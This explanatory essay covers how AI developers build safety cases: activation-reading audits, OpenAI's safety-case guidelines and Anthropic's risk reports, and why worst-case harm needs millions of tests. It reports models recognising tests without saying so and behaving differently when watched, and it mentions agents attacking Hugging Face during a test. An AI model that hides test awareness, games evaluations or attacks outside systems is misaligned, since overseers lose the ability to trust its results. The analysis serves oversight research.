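Developers can check for leftover awareness by reading the model's activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. On Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. It can also reveal when a model has inferred a user's gender from context.

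Measuring how often a model recognises a test is still easier than measuring what difference this makes. In November 2026, cheema criticised the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 on this point in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. According to the card, evaluation awareness seemed to influence a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three recent models. But cheema found almost nothing in the card about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A reader who knows only the 43% can't tell how far to discount the other results.

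### What OpenAI says a safety case should contain

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on September 28, 2026, two months after its agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

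The technical part of the guidelines covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do and automatically pause a run if a serious alert goes unanswered. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment.

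The operational part addresses some of the criticism about false confidence. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that someone from another team must look for flaws in the case and write a dissent report, and that the training team must respond. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to verify the claims, and the company needs a plan to pause all affected runs if it discovers a problem that undermines the case.

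These rules for handling defeaters are sensible, and most of them could be used for a résumé screen. Their weakness is that the reviewers with a veto work for the company. OpenAI has since agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models. It did so in November, when its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also said that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* says that, under the plan for outside assessment, Apollo Research will examine claims such as "training did not incentivize subversion", and Goodfire will analyse the models' internals. He welcomes the arrangement but says that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

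Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, already arranges its risk assessment as eight main claims about misalignment, some with subclaims, followed by a list of limitations. One limitation is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic has also lowered its confidence in response to new evidence. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of the earlier "very low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. An employer that discovers a gap on an untested signal should revise its claim in the same way.

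### Which lessons carry over from fairness to safety

The two kinds of case differ in ways that affect how much an edit can prove:

| | Résumé screen | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable outcomes | The employer can count interviews within days. | The most serious outcomes are rare, and nobody can safely produce them for a test. |
| Average or worst case | A small average gap may be acceptable. | A single failure may be unacceptable. |
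| Labelled examples | Engineers can write two résumés that differ only in the name. | Researchers have few confirmed examples of a model hiding its intentions. |
| Behaviour under test | Test résumés can look exactly like real ones. | The model may recognise a staged scenario and act differently. |

Showing that worst-case harm is rare can take far more tests than measuring average harm. For the résumé screen, 960 pairs were enough to show that the gap was within 2.5 points. But suppose a developer wants to show that a model takes a catastrophic action in fewer than one in a million tasks. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so the developer needs about 3 million realistic tests without a failure. If the model performs 10 million tasks a month, a rate of one in a million would still mean about ten catastrophic actions a month.

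An edit that reduces average misconduct may add little to a safety case. Lowering the rate from 1% to 0.1% would be an impressive research result, but it would leave 10,000 incidents in 10 million tasks. If one of those could be catastrophic, the developer needs other protections, such as containment and monitoring, and the safety case should describe the edit as at most one of several protections.

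The lack of labelled examples makes it harder to know what the edit changes. Engineers can test a race direction on new names, colleges and addresses, but to test a deception direction they would need real cases of deception, and they mostly have stories, role-play and staged temptations. Researchers can partly get around this by training a model to misbehave and then checking whether a method finds the problem, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with their auditing tool. This provides labelled examples, but a flaw planted on purpose may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

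Much of the method for checking an edit carries over to safety cases. A developer that suppresses evaluation awareness needs the same random controls, realistic pushes, fresh test data and full log of runs as the employer. If the developer proposes to keep an edit in the released model, an outsider should be able to confirm that it is there.

In hiring, outcome tests come first because they are easy to run and realistic, and internal evidence supplements them. That ranking is harder to apply to a safety case, where outcome tests are weaker because the model may recognise them and they can't include the worst events. Internal evidence can therefore contribute more, but the best way to check it is missing. Karvonen and Marks could confirm that their edit worked by counting interviews, but there is no comparable count for a catastrophe that has not happened.

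A developer can build a case from several arguments that would fail for different reasons. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic intends to maintain parallel lines of argument because more realistic tests may not be enough. If two arguments are each sufficient, and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But a behavioural test and a rerun with the model's internals edited may not be independent, because they often use the same scenarios and sometimes the same model to judge the answers. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* similarly objects that agreement between evaluators from one model family may reflect shared assumptions. If both arguments depend on the same unrealistic scenario, both are wrong whenever that scenario is misleading, and the chance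 of error stays close to 10%.
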